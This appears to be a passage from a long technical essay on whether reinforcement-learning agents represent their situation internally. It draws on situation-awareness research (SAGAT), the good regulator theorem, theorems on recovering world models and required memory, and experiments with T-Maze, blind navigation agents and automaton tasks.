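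Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires the possibility of error. Harding makes it a criterion because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so the possibility of error need not be a criterion. For instance, a policy may represent the pedestrian correctly and still choose badly. But errors can be good evidence of representation even if they are not part of its definition. The state of the layer normally agrees with the state of the world, and when it does not, we can see which of the two the action depends on.

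To call a state wrong, we also need a standard for what it should indicate. *Use and usability* gives the example of objects that look like faces and cause the same activity in a brain area as real faces. If the task is to detect faces, the activity misrepresents the objects. Without a task or some notion of a usable format, the activity only correlates with a certain kind of shape. For a policy, the reward helps to define the task, but it may not settle whether a layer should indicate "approaching" or merely "worth braking for".

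*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes four relations among features, neural responses and their downstream effects. Few neuroscience studies provide evidence for all four, and a strong case for representation requires several studies together.

### Questioning a pilot in the middle of a flight

Researchers who study people have a similar problem, because a pilot can fly well by luck or habit, or fly badly despite understanding the situation. Endsley addressed this with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the researcher freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and asks questions at each of the three levels of awareness. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulation. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, for example, participants in a flight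 simulator answered 38 questions during six pauses. They had to turn to the right to write their answers, so they could not see the displays.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews of such measures. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected 85.5% of the differences in awareness that researchers had expected between conditions. In the 64 studies that used it as intended, it detected 94%. Another method, in which operators answer questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible, detected 64%. Operators' ratings of their own awareness mostly did not correlate with SAGAT scores, and seemed to reflect confidence and workload instead.

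Much of this procedure can be applied to networks. The simulator can supply the labels, and the questions can cover perception, comprehension and projection separately. Questioning people away from their displays corresponds to probing a network for things that are no longer in its input. Moens and colleagues also reject performance as a substitute for measuring awareness, because other factors affect performance. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, likewise separates awareness from decision and action. High reward is therefore not a measure of how well a policy assesses its situation.

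The main difference is that a pilot understands the question and answers it, whereas a policy has no output for answers. The researcher has to train a probe to provide one, which is why probing needs control tasks and SAGAT does not. Networks are otherwise easier to study. Reviews differ on whether SAGAT's pauses disturb people's performance, but a researcher can record a network's activations at every step without affecting its performance. Researchers can also edit those activations directly, which they cannot do with a pilot's belief about where another aircraft is.

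Both methods depend on the researcher choosing the right questions. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* warns that measures of drivers' awareness may rest on researchers' prior ideas of what it consists of. A probe for "approaching" could likewise miss the network's assessment of the situation if the network instead represents the time until the pedestrian's path meets the car's.

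### Whether situation awareness is more than a label

Some critics doubt that these methods measure anything real. In 1995, John Flach warned that investigators can reason in a circle, inferring from an operator's error that the operator lost situation awareness, and then explaining the error by that loss. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen's *Situation Awareness: Valid or Fallacious?* (2015), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel developed this criticism in 2004, calling situation awareness a "folk model", a common-sense explanation that lacks substance and does not show how a failure came about. Moens and colleagues quote another critic who calls the term "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

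Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, argues that criticisms of the three-level model rest on misunderstandings of it. Endsley has also defended situation awareness as a distinct construct that is supported by theory and helps designers find faults in a system. The stronger part of this defence is that SAGAT measures awareness separately from the error that awareness is supposed to explain. Predictions based on SAGAT can therefore fail, and in sport the scores did not significantly predict performance. However, some of the supporting evidence is circular. One meta-analysis linking measures of awareness to performance included only statistically significant positive correlations, which guaranteed a favourable result.

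If we infer implicit situation assessment from an agent's strategic play and then use that assessment to explain the play, our reasoning may be circular. Probes and interventions avoid this problem as long as researchers obtain the labels and directions independently of the agent's success, and report failed tests as well as successful ones.

*Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (Flach, 2015) raises a further objection that better measurement does not remove. It contrasts a focus on structures of the mind with a view of the mind as a means of adapting to the demands of situations. On the second view, awareness cannot be studied apart from the environment. If a car relies on its own reduced speed as a trace of a hidden pedestrian, holding that speed constant would show that the layers contain no memory of the pedestrian, but it would also remove what the car had been using to cope.

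## Whether competent action requires a model of the situation

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for a representation inside a particular network. They can also try to prove what an agent must contain without examining its network, assuming only that it performs well. The oldest such result dates from 1970, and the strongest date from 2025 and 2026. Most of these results concern world models, or knowledge of how the environment changes under each action. This differs from knowledge of the current situation, which limits what the theorems can show about situation assessment.

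### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that controlling anything well requires making a model of it. They thought this result would help designers of air traffic control, and that it meant the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their set-up, the system is in some state $s$, which occurs with a fixed probability. The regulator gives a response $r$ with probability $p(r \mid s)$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

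$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

as small as possible, which means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response in each state. Its behaviour is then a function from states to responses, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response in a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal, lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator gives in one state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them.

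Suppose the three situations at the pedestrian crossing are equally likely and the outcome is either "stopped" or "passed". A car that always brakes when a pedestrian is on the crossing or approaching it, and brakes at random half the time when the pedestrian is leaving, stops five times in six, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the car correctly drives on whenever the pedestrian is leaving, the entropy rises to 0.92 bits. If it brakes in all three situations, the entropy is zero. By this standard, the best regulator is a car that always brakes, and its "model" of the crossing is a function that returns "brake" in every situation.

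Richens and colleagues object to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem because a constant policy is no evidence that an agent knows anything about its environment. Erdogan (2021), in *good regulator theorem*, points out that Conant and Ashby's "model" is what reinforcement learning calls a policy. The theorem then shows only that a regulator must act differently in two states if they need different actions to reach the same outcome, which is nearly trivial. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, extends the complaint to a related result in control theory. Both results use a definition of "internal model" that also fits systems without one. Thobani argues that a real model has to make predictions that represent variables in the system, in a form that the agent can use.

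These objections show that the theorem does not prove that hidden layers assess situations. It does not support the opposite view either, because a regulator that contains a detailed model also satisfies the theorem.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the true state, although inferring the state from data is the hard part. In Wentworth's repaired version, the agent first receives some data $X$ and stores a memory $M$. It then learns which of many "games" it has to play, and acts. The agent must play every game optimally while storing as little as possible. If, for any two different beliefs about the state $S$, at least one game has a different best strategy under each, then $M$ must correspond one-to-one to the belief $P(S \mid X)$.

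For example, suppose a car has driven past part of a street, and its observations justify a probability $p$ that somebody is standing behind a parked van. The car then receives information about how urgent the journey is, and it should brake if $p$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the urgency. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 lead to the same action at most thresholds, but not at 0.15. If any threshold may come up, the memory has to preserve $p$ exactly. If the threshold is always 0.5, a single bit is enough. An agent with many possible tasks therefore needs something close to a full assessment, while an agent with one task needs only what that task requires, as the third answer holds. Trained networks do not usually store the minimum, but a network that must handle any threshold still has to preserve $p$, whatever else it may store.

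### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a much stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. Their environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay constant, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent fully observes the state and chooses each action deterministically, based on its goal and its history so far.

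A simple goal specifies a set of states or actions and a time: now, the next step or eventually. Composite goals join simple goals in sequences, as alternatives, or both. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy. With $\delta = 0.2$, it must succeed at least 40% of the time where the best policy would succeed 50%.

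Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For any depth above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the error in the probability is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.011 at depth 5,001. A long horizon can make up for poor performance, since the error is also at most about 0.011 for an agent that maintains a failure rate of 0.9 up to depth 40,001.

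The bound is less informative for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, the permitted error at depth 51 is 0.022, more than twice the probability, so the agent could act as though the event never happens. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. This is a serious gap for a self-driving car, because most pedestrians at the kerb do not suddenly step out.

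An observer can extract the estimate by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose that whenever the car creeps towards a pedestrian at the kerb, she steps out with probability 0.3. The goal requires ten such encounters. The car meets it by flashing its lights first if she then steps out at most $k$ times, or by sounding its horn first if she then steps out more than $k$ times. The lights and the horn do not affect her and only commit the car to one of the two options.

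With $k = 2$, the chance that she steps out at most twice is 0.38 and the chance that she steps out more often is 0.62, so the car should sound its horn. With $k = 3$, the chance that she steps out at most three times is 0.65, so the car should flash its lights. An observer who raises $k$ from zero sees the car switch from horn to lights at $k = 3$, and dividing 3 by 10 gives the estimate 0.3.

An imperfect agent's choices also reveal its model of the situation. With a failure rate of 0.2, the car needs at least a 0.49 chance of success at $k = 2$. Flashing its lights would give only 0.38, so it must switch at $k = 3$, as a perfect agent would. With a failure rate of 0.4, a chance of 0.37 is enough, so the car may switch at $k = 2$ and the estimate may fall to 0.2. More encounters make the estimate finer, and $N$ encounters correspond to a goal of depth $2N+1$.

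The proof uses only a small family of such goals, so it assumes less competence than it first appears to, though these goals are unlike anything in ordinary training. It also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as a fatal collision.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and gave them goals of depth up to 600. As goal depth rose from 10 to 600, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps of experience, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked when average performance was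 good.

The test is less persuasive than it sounds, for two reasons. If the mean error covers all 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, as the paper describes it, guessing zero for every probability would give an error of 0.05. Only the better-trained agents, queried with deeper goals, improved on that. More importantly, the agents were model-based. They learned a model from experience and planned with it, though the recovery procedure had no access to it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that a model-free network acquires one.

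### What this world model leaves out

For agents with many long-range goals, the theorem counts against Brooks's proposal that the world can serve as its own model. It supports the first answer on projection, Endsley's third level, since such an agent must in some sense have information about what each action leads to. But the theorem assumes perception and comprehension, because the agent receives the true state at every step and never has to work out from pixels that a pedestrian is approaching.

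The recovered model can also leave out relations between simultaneous events. Suppose two pedestrians always step off the kerb together, either because one follows the other or because both react to a signal. The transition probabilities may be the same in both cases. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can then be optimal for every goal without any information about which explanation is true. The agent would need to distinguish them only if the environment changed, for instance if one of the pedestrians were absent.

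A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to lead to one of the desired states. If braking avoids a collision with probability 0.9 and driving on with probability 0.6, it brakes, as it would if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. More generally, its whole policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability. To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities.

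This supports the reactive view, but only for a narrow class of agents. A short-sighted agent's choices still reveal which of two actions makes an outcome more likely, although they don't bound either probability. The agent may also need a good deal of comprehension to recognise the state in which it has to choose. The theorem shows that such an agent doesn't need a predictive model, but it leaves open whether the agent needs to assess its current situation.

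### Random policies and hidden states

The original theorem assumes a deterministic policy and full observability, which excludes many trained policies because they often sample their actions and seldom observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A model can be recovered from a random policy only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin over every either-or goal gets at least half the best possible success rate, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the two differ enough, so an observer can still locate the switch. A capable agent therefore still needs a model, but randomness makes it harder to recover. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the maximum error after 25 encounters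 is about 0.21, compared with 0.11 for an agent without randomness. After 2,500 encounters, the figures are 0.015 and 0.011.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. Each goal has only two options, such as "she steps out at the next encounter" or "she stays put at the next $k$ encounters". If she steps out with probability 0.3, staying put is the better choice for $k = 3$, since $0.7^3 = 0.34$, and the worse one for $k = 4$, since $0.7^4 = 0.24$. An observer can infer from an optimal agent's two answers alone that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

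The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state produces the same observation and the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that after the first action, the agent can move at random. Since there is no time limit, it will eventually reach the required state as often as the goal demands, and it may achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so. Only the first choice is difficult, and the agent needs only the transition probability to make it.

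An agent could therefore have a perfect world model in this sense and no information about whether a pedestrian is behind the van. The result strengthens the case for world models but not for situation assessment. It also assumes that goals are defined in terms of true states. Cifuentes notes that if goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always received the same observation could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. The theorem might also be false if agents were penalized for taking too long.

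### Bets that require a memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to situation assessment by asking what an agent must retain about its own history. The argument starts from a simple bet. One of two outcomes has probability $\tfrac12 + m$, where $m$ is the margin, and the agent puts probability $w$ on the wrong one. Its chance of winning is $\tfrac12 + m - 2mw$. Its regret is the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible chance:

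$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = \frac{4m}{1+2m}\,w.$$

At a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 2/3, so a regret of 0.1 allows at most 0.15 probability on the wrong bet. At a margin of 0.05, the same regret allows up to 0.55. An agent that performs well must therefore usually be right about clear cases, but it can often be wrong about close ones.

Because the lemma applies to each bet separately, Nayebi requires only low regret on average, whereas Richens and colleagues require the agent to meet a minimum standard on every goal. Nayebi's guarantee is weaker as a result. For an agent with an average regret of 0.1 in a fully observed environment, the bound on the mean error of the recovered probabilities never drops below 0.1, however deep the goals are.

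For hidden states, the bets concern future observations. Each bet is on a test, which consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result. For example, if the car drives on for two seconds, will a pedestrian appear from behind the van? The agent bets yes or no based on its memory $M$, which can be any summary of its history.

Two histories can end in the same camera frame. In one, a pedestrian has just walked behind the van, and the probability that she appears is 0.75. In the other, the street was empty, and the probability is 0.25. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet "yes" with the same probability $q$ each time. It makes the worse bet with probability $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second. Its regrets are $\tfrac23(1-q)$ and $\tfrac23 q$, which average 1/3 for any $q$.

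Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem generalises this. Let $m$ now be the minimum margin on each side, and let $u$ be the share of evaluation cases in which the memory merges two such histories and the test calls for opposite bets. Then

$$\text{average regret} \ge \frac{u}{2}\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If merged histories of the kind above made up 30% of the cases, the average regret would be at least 0.1, so an agent with lower regret must distinguish more of them. This result is the theorems' strongest support for the first answer, because it concerns information about the current situation that the sensors no longer provide.

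This does not show that the memory contains a complete belief state, because yes-or-no bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that two environments with different probabilities can have the same best bet for every test. To recover the probabilities, an observer has to let the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15. Varying the lottery serves the same purpose as varying the urgency of the journey in the example of Wentworth's theorem.

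The evaluation must also include some cases where the answer is clearly "yes" and some where it is clearly "no". Otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same answer, which is also the loophole in Conant and Ashby's theorem. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The results therefore support the third answer as much as the first, because they show that an agent needs a memory of the situation, but only one as detailed as its tasks demand.

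Nayebi also proves that two agents will sort histories into the same groups if both have vanishing regret on the same tests and neither makes unnecessary distinctions. This does not establish that networks keep only what reward requires, because the proof assumes that the agents make no unnecessary distinctions, and Albers's larger networks did make such distinctions.

### An agent that is not told which world it is in

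*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) considers an agent that has to work in several environments, or domains, without being told which one it is in. Suppose that good policies in two domains pass through the same state, but no action there is right in both. With the same memory, the agent would behave the same way in both domains, so an agent that does well in both must reach that state with a different memory in each.

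The theorem also gives a minimum size for the difference. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for each domain, $g$ the gap in value between right and wrong actions at the shared state, $\rho$ the minimum probability that a good policy reaches that state, and $t$ the time of arrival. For each domain, let $\eta = \varepsilon/(\rho\gamma^t g)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The distance between the two distributions of memories, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then at least $1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2$. For example, if good policies always reach the state, discounting is negligible, $g = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, then each $\eta$ is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. If the two domains were equally common, someone who saw only the memory could then identify the domain at least 90% of the time.

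The agent's memory need not differ between domains that call for the same actions, even if the domains work differently. As with Nayebi's theorem, the memory must contain the hidden context when that context affects which action to take, and this again fits the third answer.

Yamin and colleagues add a theorem about world models, which shows that a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from the memory if the memory is good enough to predict the values of certain extra goals. The value of each goal is, by design, an average over the possible next states. The theorem assumes most of what it concludes, because a memory that predicts enough of these averages already contains the transition probabilities in another form.

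They illustrated both theorems in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should reach, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The table gives averages over eight training runs. The third column shows how accurately a linear probe identified the domain when the agent came back to the fork after trying an arm. The last column shows how often a decoder mispredicted the next position at the fork. The figure in brackets is the error rate from always guessing the most common position.

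| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on return | Decoder error at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Last three steps as input | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, positions only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |

A memoryless agent given the domain as an input succeeded every time. The agent with neither memory nor this input scored below the 0.50 it could have achieved by always choosing the same arm, because it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. The probe performed at chance for every probed agent on first arrival at the fork, since nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are swapped.

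The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each domain. On that first arrival, such a policy goes straight to the correct arm, while an agent that cannot yet know the domain has to guess. No agent in ForkWorld can therefore come close enough to the theorem's standard for it to apply. The experiment is still good evidence for the underlying idea, since the agents that succeeded did separate the domains once they had evidence. But greater success did not always come with a more recoverable model. Among the agents with memory, the decoder improved least over guessing on the most successful one.

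### What follows for a policy with one goal

A typical Atari policy has a single goal, unlike the agents in most of these theorems. It receives images but no instructions, so an observer cannot use instructions to find out from its behavior whether a transition happens more or less than $k$ times in ten.

One such policy can reveal very little about the environment's transition probabilities. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 pairs of state and action, each with 19 free transition probabilities, for a total of 1,900. There are $5^{20}$ possible policies that pick one action in each state, so a policy for one goal carries at most about 46 bits of information, which is too little to specify whether each probability is above or below one half.

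A network that estimates action values, like the Atari network, provides more information. If its values are exact and we know the rewards, each pair of state and action gives one equation, which links the action's value to the reward and the values of the next states. That makes at most 100 equations for 1,900 unknowns, which is consistent with Grimm and colleagues' result on value-equivalent models.

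A defender of implicit assessment can answer that one demanding task contains many smaller ones. To win at StarCraft II, an agent has to choose between attacking and defending in many different situations, and some of these choices may reveal probabilities, as choices between either-or goals do. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient for their result. This is plausible for complex games, but a defender would need to prove it for the task in question, or at least measure how well the agent handles the smaller choices. A high score is not enough, since an agent can earn one while handling rare situations badly.

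Even for agents with many goals, the theorem of Richens and colleagues shows only that the policy as a whole contains the information. They write that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This holds for the activations across all goals taken together, but no single decision requires the transition probability. When the car faces the either-or goal with $k = 2$, it needs to get only one comparison right, and the observer finds the value 0.3 by combining the car's choices for several values of $k$. A huge table with one entry per goal and state would pass the same test. Ginsberg's argument about size makes such a table implausible for a real network, but the theorem does not exclude it. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

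The memory theorems are more informative about a network's interior. In a recurrent network, the policy can use information about earlier frames only through the hidden state, so if two histories with the same current inputs require different actions, their hidden states must differ. This applies even to a single goal, such as braking only when somebody has walked behind the van.

The required difference may be no more than one bit, which could mean "a pedestrian is behind the van" or merely "brake soon". Either meaning satisfies the theorem. The theorem also assumes an agent that already performs well, so we cannot infer from it whether training on reward will produce such an agent. That has to be tested with experiments on memory.

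## Whether reward teaches a network what it cannot see

Once a pedestrian has walked behind a parked van, she no longer appears in the camera frames that a driving policy receives. A car that still brakes for her must use information kept from earlier frames, unless its own low speed indicates that she was there. Nayebi's theorem shows that an agent needs this kind of memory to do well on suitable tests, but not that training on reward produces it. To find out whether it does, researchers have hidden part of an environment, trained a recurrent network in it, and looked for the hidden part in the activations that the network carries from one step to the next.

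### Memories that come to match the belief state

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate action values in two kinds of small environment. In T-Maze, the first observation indicates whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor of length 50 or 100. The agent has to walk to the end and turn toward the treasure. In Mountain Hike, the agent crosses hilly terrain with only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder version, it also starts out facing an unknown direction.

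The researchers knew the rules of both environments, so they could compute the belief state, exactly in T-Maze and approximately in Mountain Hike. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between the belief and the network's memory. Both the mutual information and the return rose in every environment. The shorter T-Maze has 102 states in which the agent can still act, and an optimal agent visits them equally often, so the memory can hold at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with fewer than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

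Only one of those 6.67 bits concerns the treasure. The other 5.67 give the agent's position among 51 places, so a high figure mainly shows that the memory tracks how far the agent has walked. The agent's correct turn at the junction is better evidence that the memory holds the treasure's location. Before the junction, the location doesn't affect the value of any action, so a network that merged all inputs with equal action values would lose this information before the agent got there. The network retains it because training passes the error at the junction back through all the earlier steps and adjusts how the network treats the first observation.

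Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drift at random and do not affect reward, and gave the network noisy observations of them. During training, the network's memory lost information about these variables and gained information about the maze, and both trends continued long after the policy was optimal. This is good evidence for the third answer in its weaker form, that training moves a network towards what reward requires. But with four extra variables in T-Maze, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

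The results also support the first answer, since nobody told the networks to track a hidden state. In neuroscience, *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes similar representations in recurrent networks trained to estimate value. But Lambrechts and colleagues did not edit the memories to see whether behaviour changed. They also helped the T-Maze agents explore by making half of their random moves go towards the junction, so the results did not come from reward alone.

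### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received the goal's coordinates and sensed only their position and heading, so they could detect a wall only by trying to move and failing. They reached the goal in 95% of episodes in houses they had never visited. Success fell to almost zero when the researchers limited the agents' memory to the latest observation, and performance improved as the memory was lengthened, up to about a thousand steps.

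To find out what the memory contained, the researchers trained a second agent of the same design to use memories copied from the original agent at the end of its trip. They then sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. On a scale where 100% means always taking the shortest path, the original agents scored 63% and those with copied memories scored 85%, which was 13 points higher than agents given empty memories or memories from an untrained network. The copied memories were just as useful for the return trip, and the agents that received them cut out detours and crossed floor that the original agents had never touched, which a memory of the moves alone would not explain.

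Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw the floor plan from the agent's memory. The drawn and true plans overlapped by an average of 32.5% (the area both mark divided by the area either marks), compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. Another network, trained to recover the agent's past positions, made larger errors for detours that had led nowhere. The memory thus holds a partial map, limited largely to what the trip required, which fits the first and third answers equally well.

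The copying experiment shows that the memory contains usable information about the house. It is less clear that the original agent uses its own memory as a map, because the agent that used the copied memory had learned to do so separately. The results were also mixed for agents with a depth camera. The floor plan was slightly easier to decode from an untrained network by the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network did better on a measure that weights open and blocked areas equally. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. This favours Brooks's view for sighted agents, since an agent that can look again has less need to remember.

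The reward helped the blind agents considerably. At each step, it equaled the reduction in their shortest walking distance to the goal, which the simulator computed from the floor plan. Salfinger suggests a similar reward, which also builds in an assessment of the situation.

### Steering a hidden automaton

Allchin removed this help by giving a single reward at the end of each episode. The environment is a finite automaton, a machine that has a few states and moves to a next state with each incoming symbol. Training episodes last 4 to 32 symbols. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control and how much time is left, but never the automaton's state. It earns 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 if not.

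The symbols determine the state completely, so the agent doesn't have to represent uncertainty. It only has to compute the state and remember it.

The simplest example is parity, which has two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. The agent earns the reward if the final number of 1s is even. Suppose the environment draws a 1, the agent chooses 0, and the environment draws two more 1s. The number of 1s is now odd, so if the agent controls the last step, it should choose 1. If the environment controls it, the final number is equally likely to be even or odd. Each controls the last step half the time, so the best possible success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random play.

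For any automaton, Allchin computes the best possible success rate by working backwards from the end. Let $V(q, r)$ be the probability of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $\delta(q,a)$ the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $c$ the probability that the agent is in control. Then $V(q,0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for others, and

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\,\operatorname{mean}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1).$$

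The agent's score is its success rate divided by the best possible success rate. Random play on parity therefore scores 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, which could look good to someone who did not know the baseline.

Allchin also trained a linear probe to read the automaton's state from the network's activations. To check capacity, Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network with the true states as labels. It learned to output them with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if a network trained on reward does not encode the state, the cause must be the training, not the architecture.

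### How much depends on the training algorithm

Allchin compared two common algorithms, A2C and PPO. A2C adjusts the network once after each batch of episodes, towards actions that turned out better than expected. PPO makes several limited adjustments from each batch and estimates more carefully which actions deserve credit. Each algorithm either gave every step full credit for the final reward or gave less credit to steps further from the end. Besides parity, the table covers mod 3, a task in which the symbols spell a binary number that must be divisible by three. "State" is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Its highest possible value is about 0.46 for parity and 0.60 for mod 3.

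| Algorithm and credit | Parity: score | Parity: state | Mod 3: score | Mod 3: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With A2C, the parity networks played no better than chance and contained almost no trace of the state. PPO improved both, though the results varied a lot between runs. Five times as much training with A2C and full credit raised the score on mod 3 from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe's result from 0.02 to 0.34, but changed nothing on parity. A negative result from one algorithm and one amount of training is therefore weak evidence that reward cannot teach a network the state.

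Even PPO did worse as the counting got harder. Allchin replaced three with larger divisors and compared each network with a reference network that received an extra loss for predicting the true state. With a divisor of three, the network trained on reward alone reached 99% of the reference network's probe result. This fell to between 52% and 61% for five, seven and nine, and to 31% for eleven. The score fell from 0.94 at three to 0.46 at eleven, while networks trained on the true states learned every counter perfectly.

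### Tasks in which no symbol erases the past

Parity is hard to learn even though it has only two states. The task of ending on a 0 also has two states, but there the latest symbol alone determines the state, so the agent can forget everything before it. In parity, a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so every earlier 1 still affects the current state. Allchin calls an automaton a permutation automaton if no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, as in parity.

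A car that has to track how many people are behind a van faces a similar problem. The number changes whenever someone walks behind the van or comes out, and one missed event makes every later count wrong. A clear view behind the van would let the car restart the count.

Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO networks on each. The state counted as missing if the probes achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing.

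| Automata | Number | State missing | State present, score below 0.85 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The state was missing for 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. Using a nonlinear probe or other thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave nearly the same classification. The percentages apply only to this sample, because Allchin deliberately included many automata of a kind that makes up only about 1% of random ones. Seven automata derived from real records, such as hospital billing and loan applications, were all non-permutation automata, and the networks learned every one.

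These failures count against the expectation that training on reward also produces assessment. They give the reactive view little support, though, because that view is meant to explain how a policy can do well without assessing anything, and most of these networks had learned neither the state nor the task. Of the 106 automata with a missing state, only 2 scored at least 0.85, and the median score was 0.48.

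A possible defence of the third answer is that the networks had discarded unnecessary distinctions. To test this, Allchin merged all states that had the same value and the same best actions at every possible time before the end. The probes then had to recover only the merged states, but no automaton changed category. This weakens the defence but does not rule it out, because the merging was cautious and may have kept some distinctions that are not needed to choose the best action at a given moment.

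### Why early choices get so little credit

Allchin's explanation starts with the effect of a single random symbol on parity. If the environment draws a symbol at random after the agent makes a choice, an even and an odd number of 1s are equally likely whatever the agent chose, so the final reward carries no information about the choice.

For other permutation automata the effect is more gradual. Let $\sigma$ be the largest fraction of the differences between states that can survive one random symbol, $s$ the number of steps still to come, $|Q|$ the number of states and $B$ a limit on how strongly one choice can affect the policy's weights. The expected learning signal for a choice is then at most

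$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\big(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big)^s.$$

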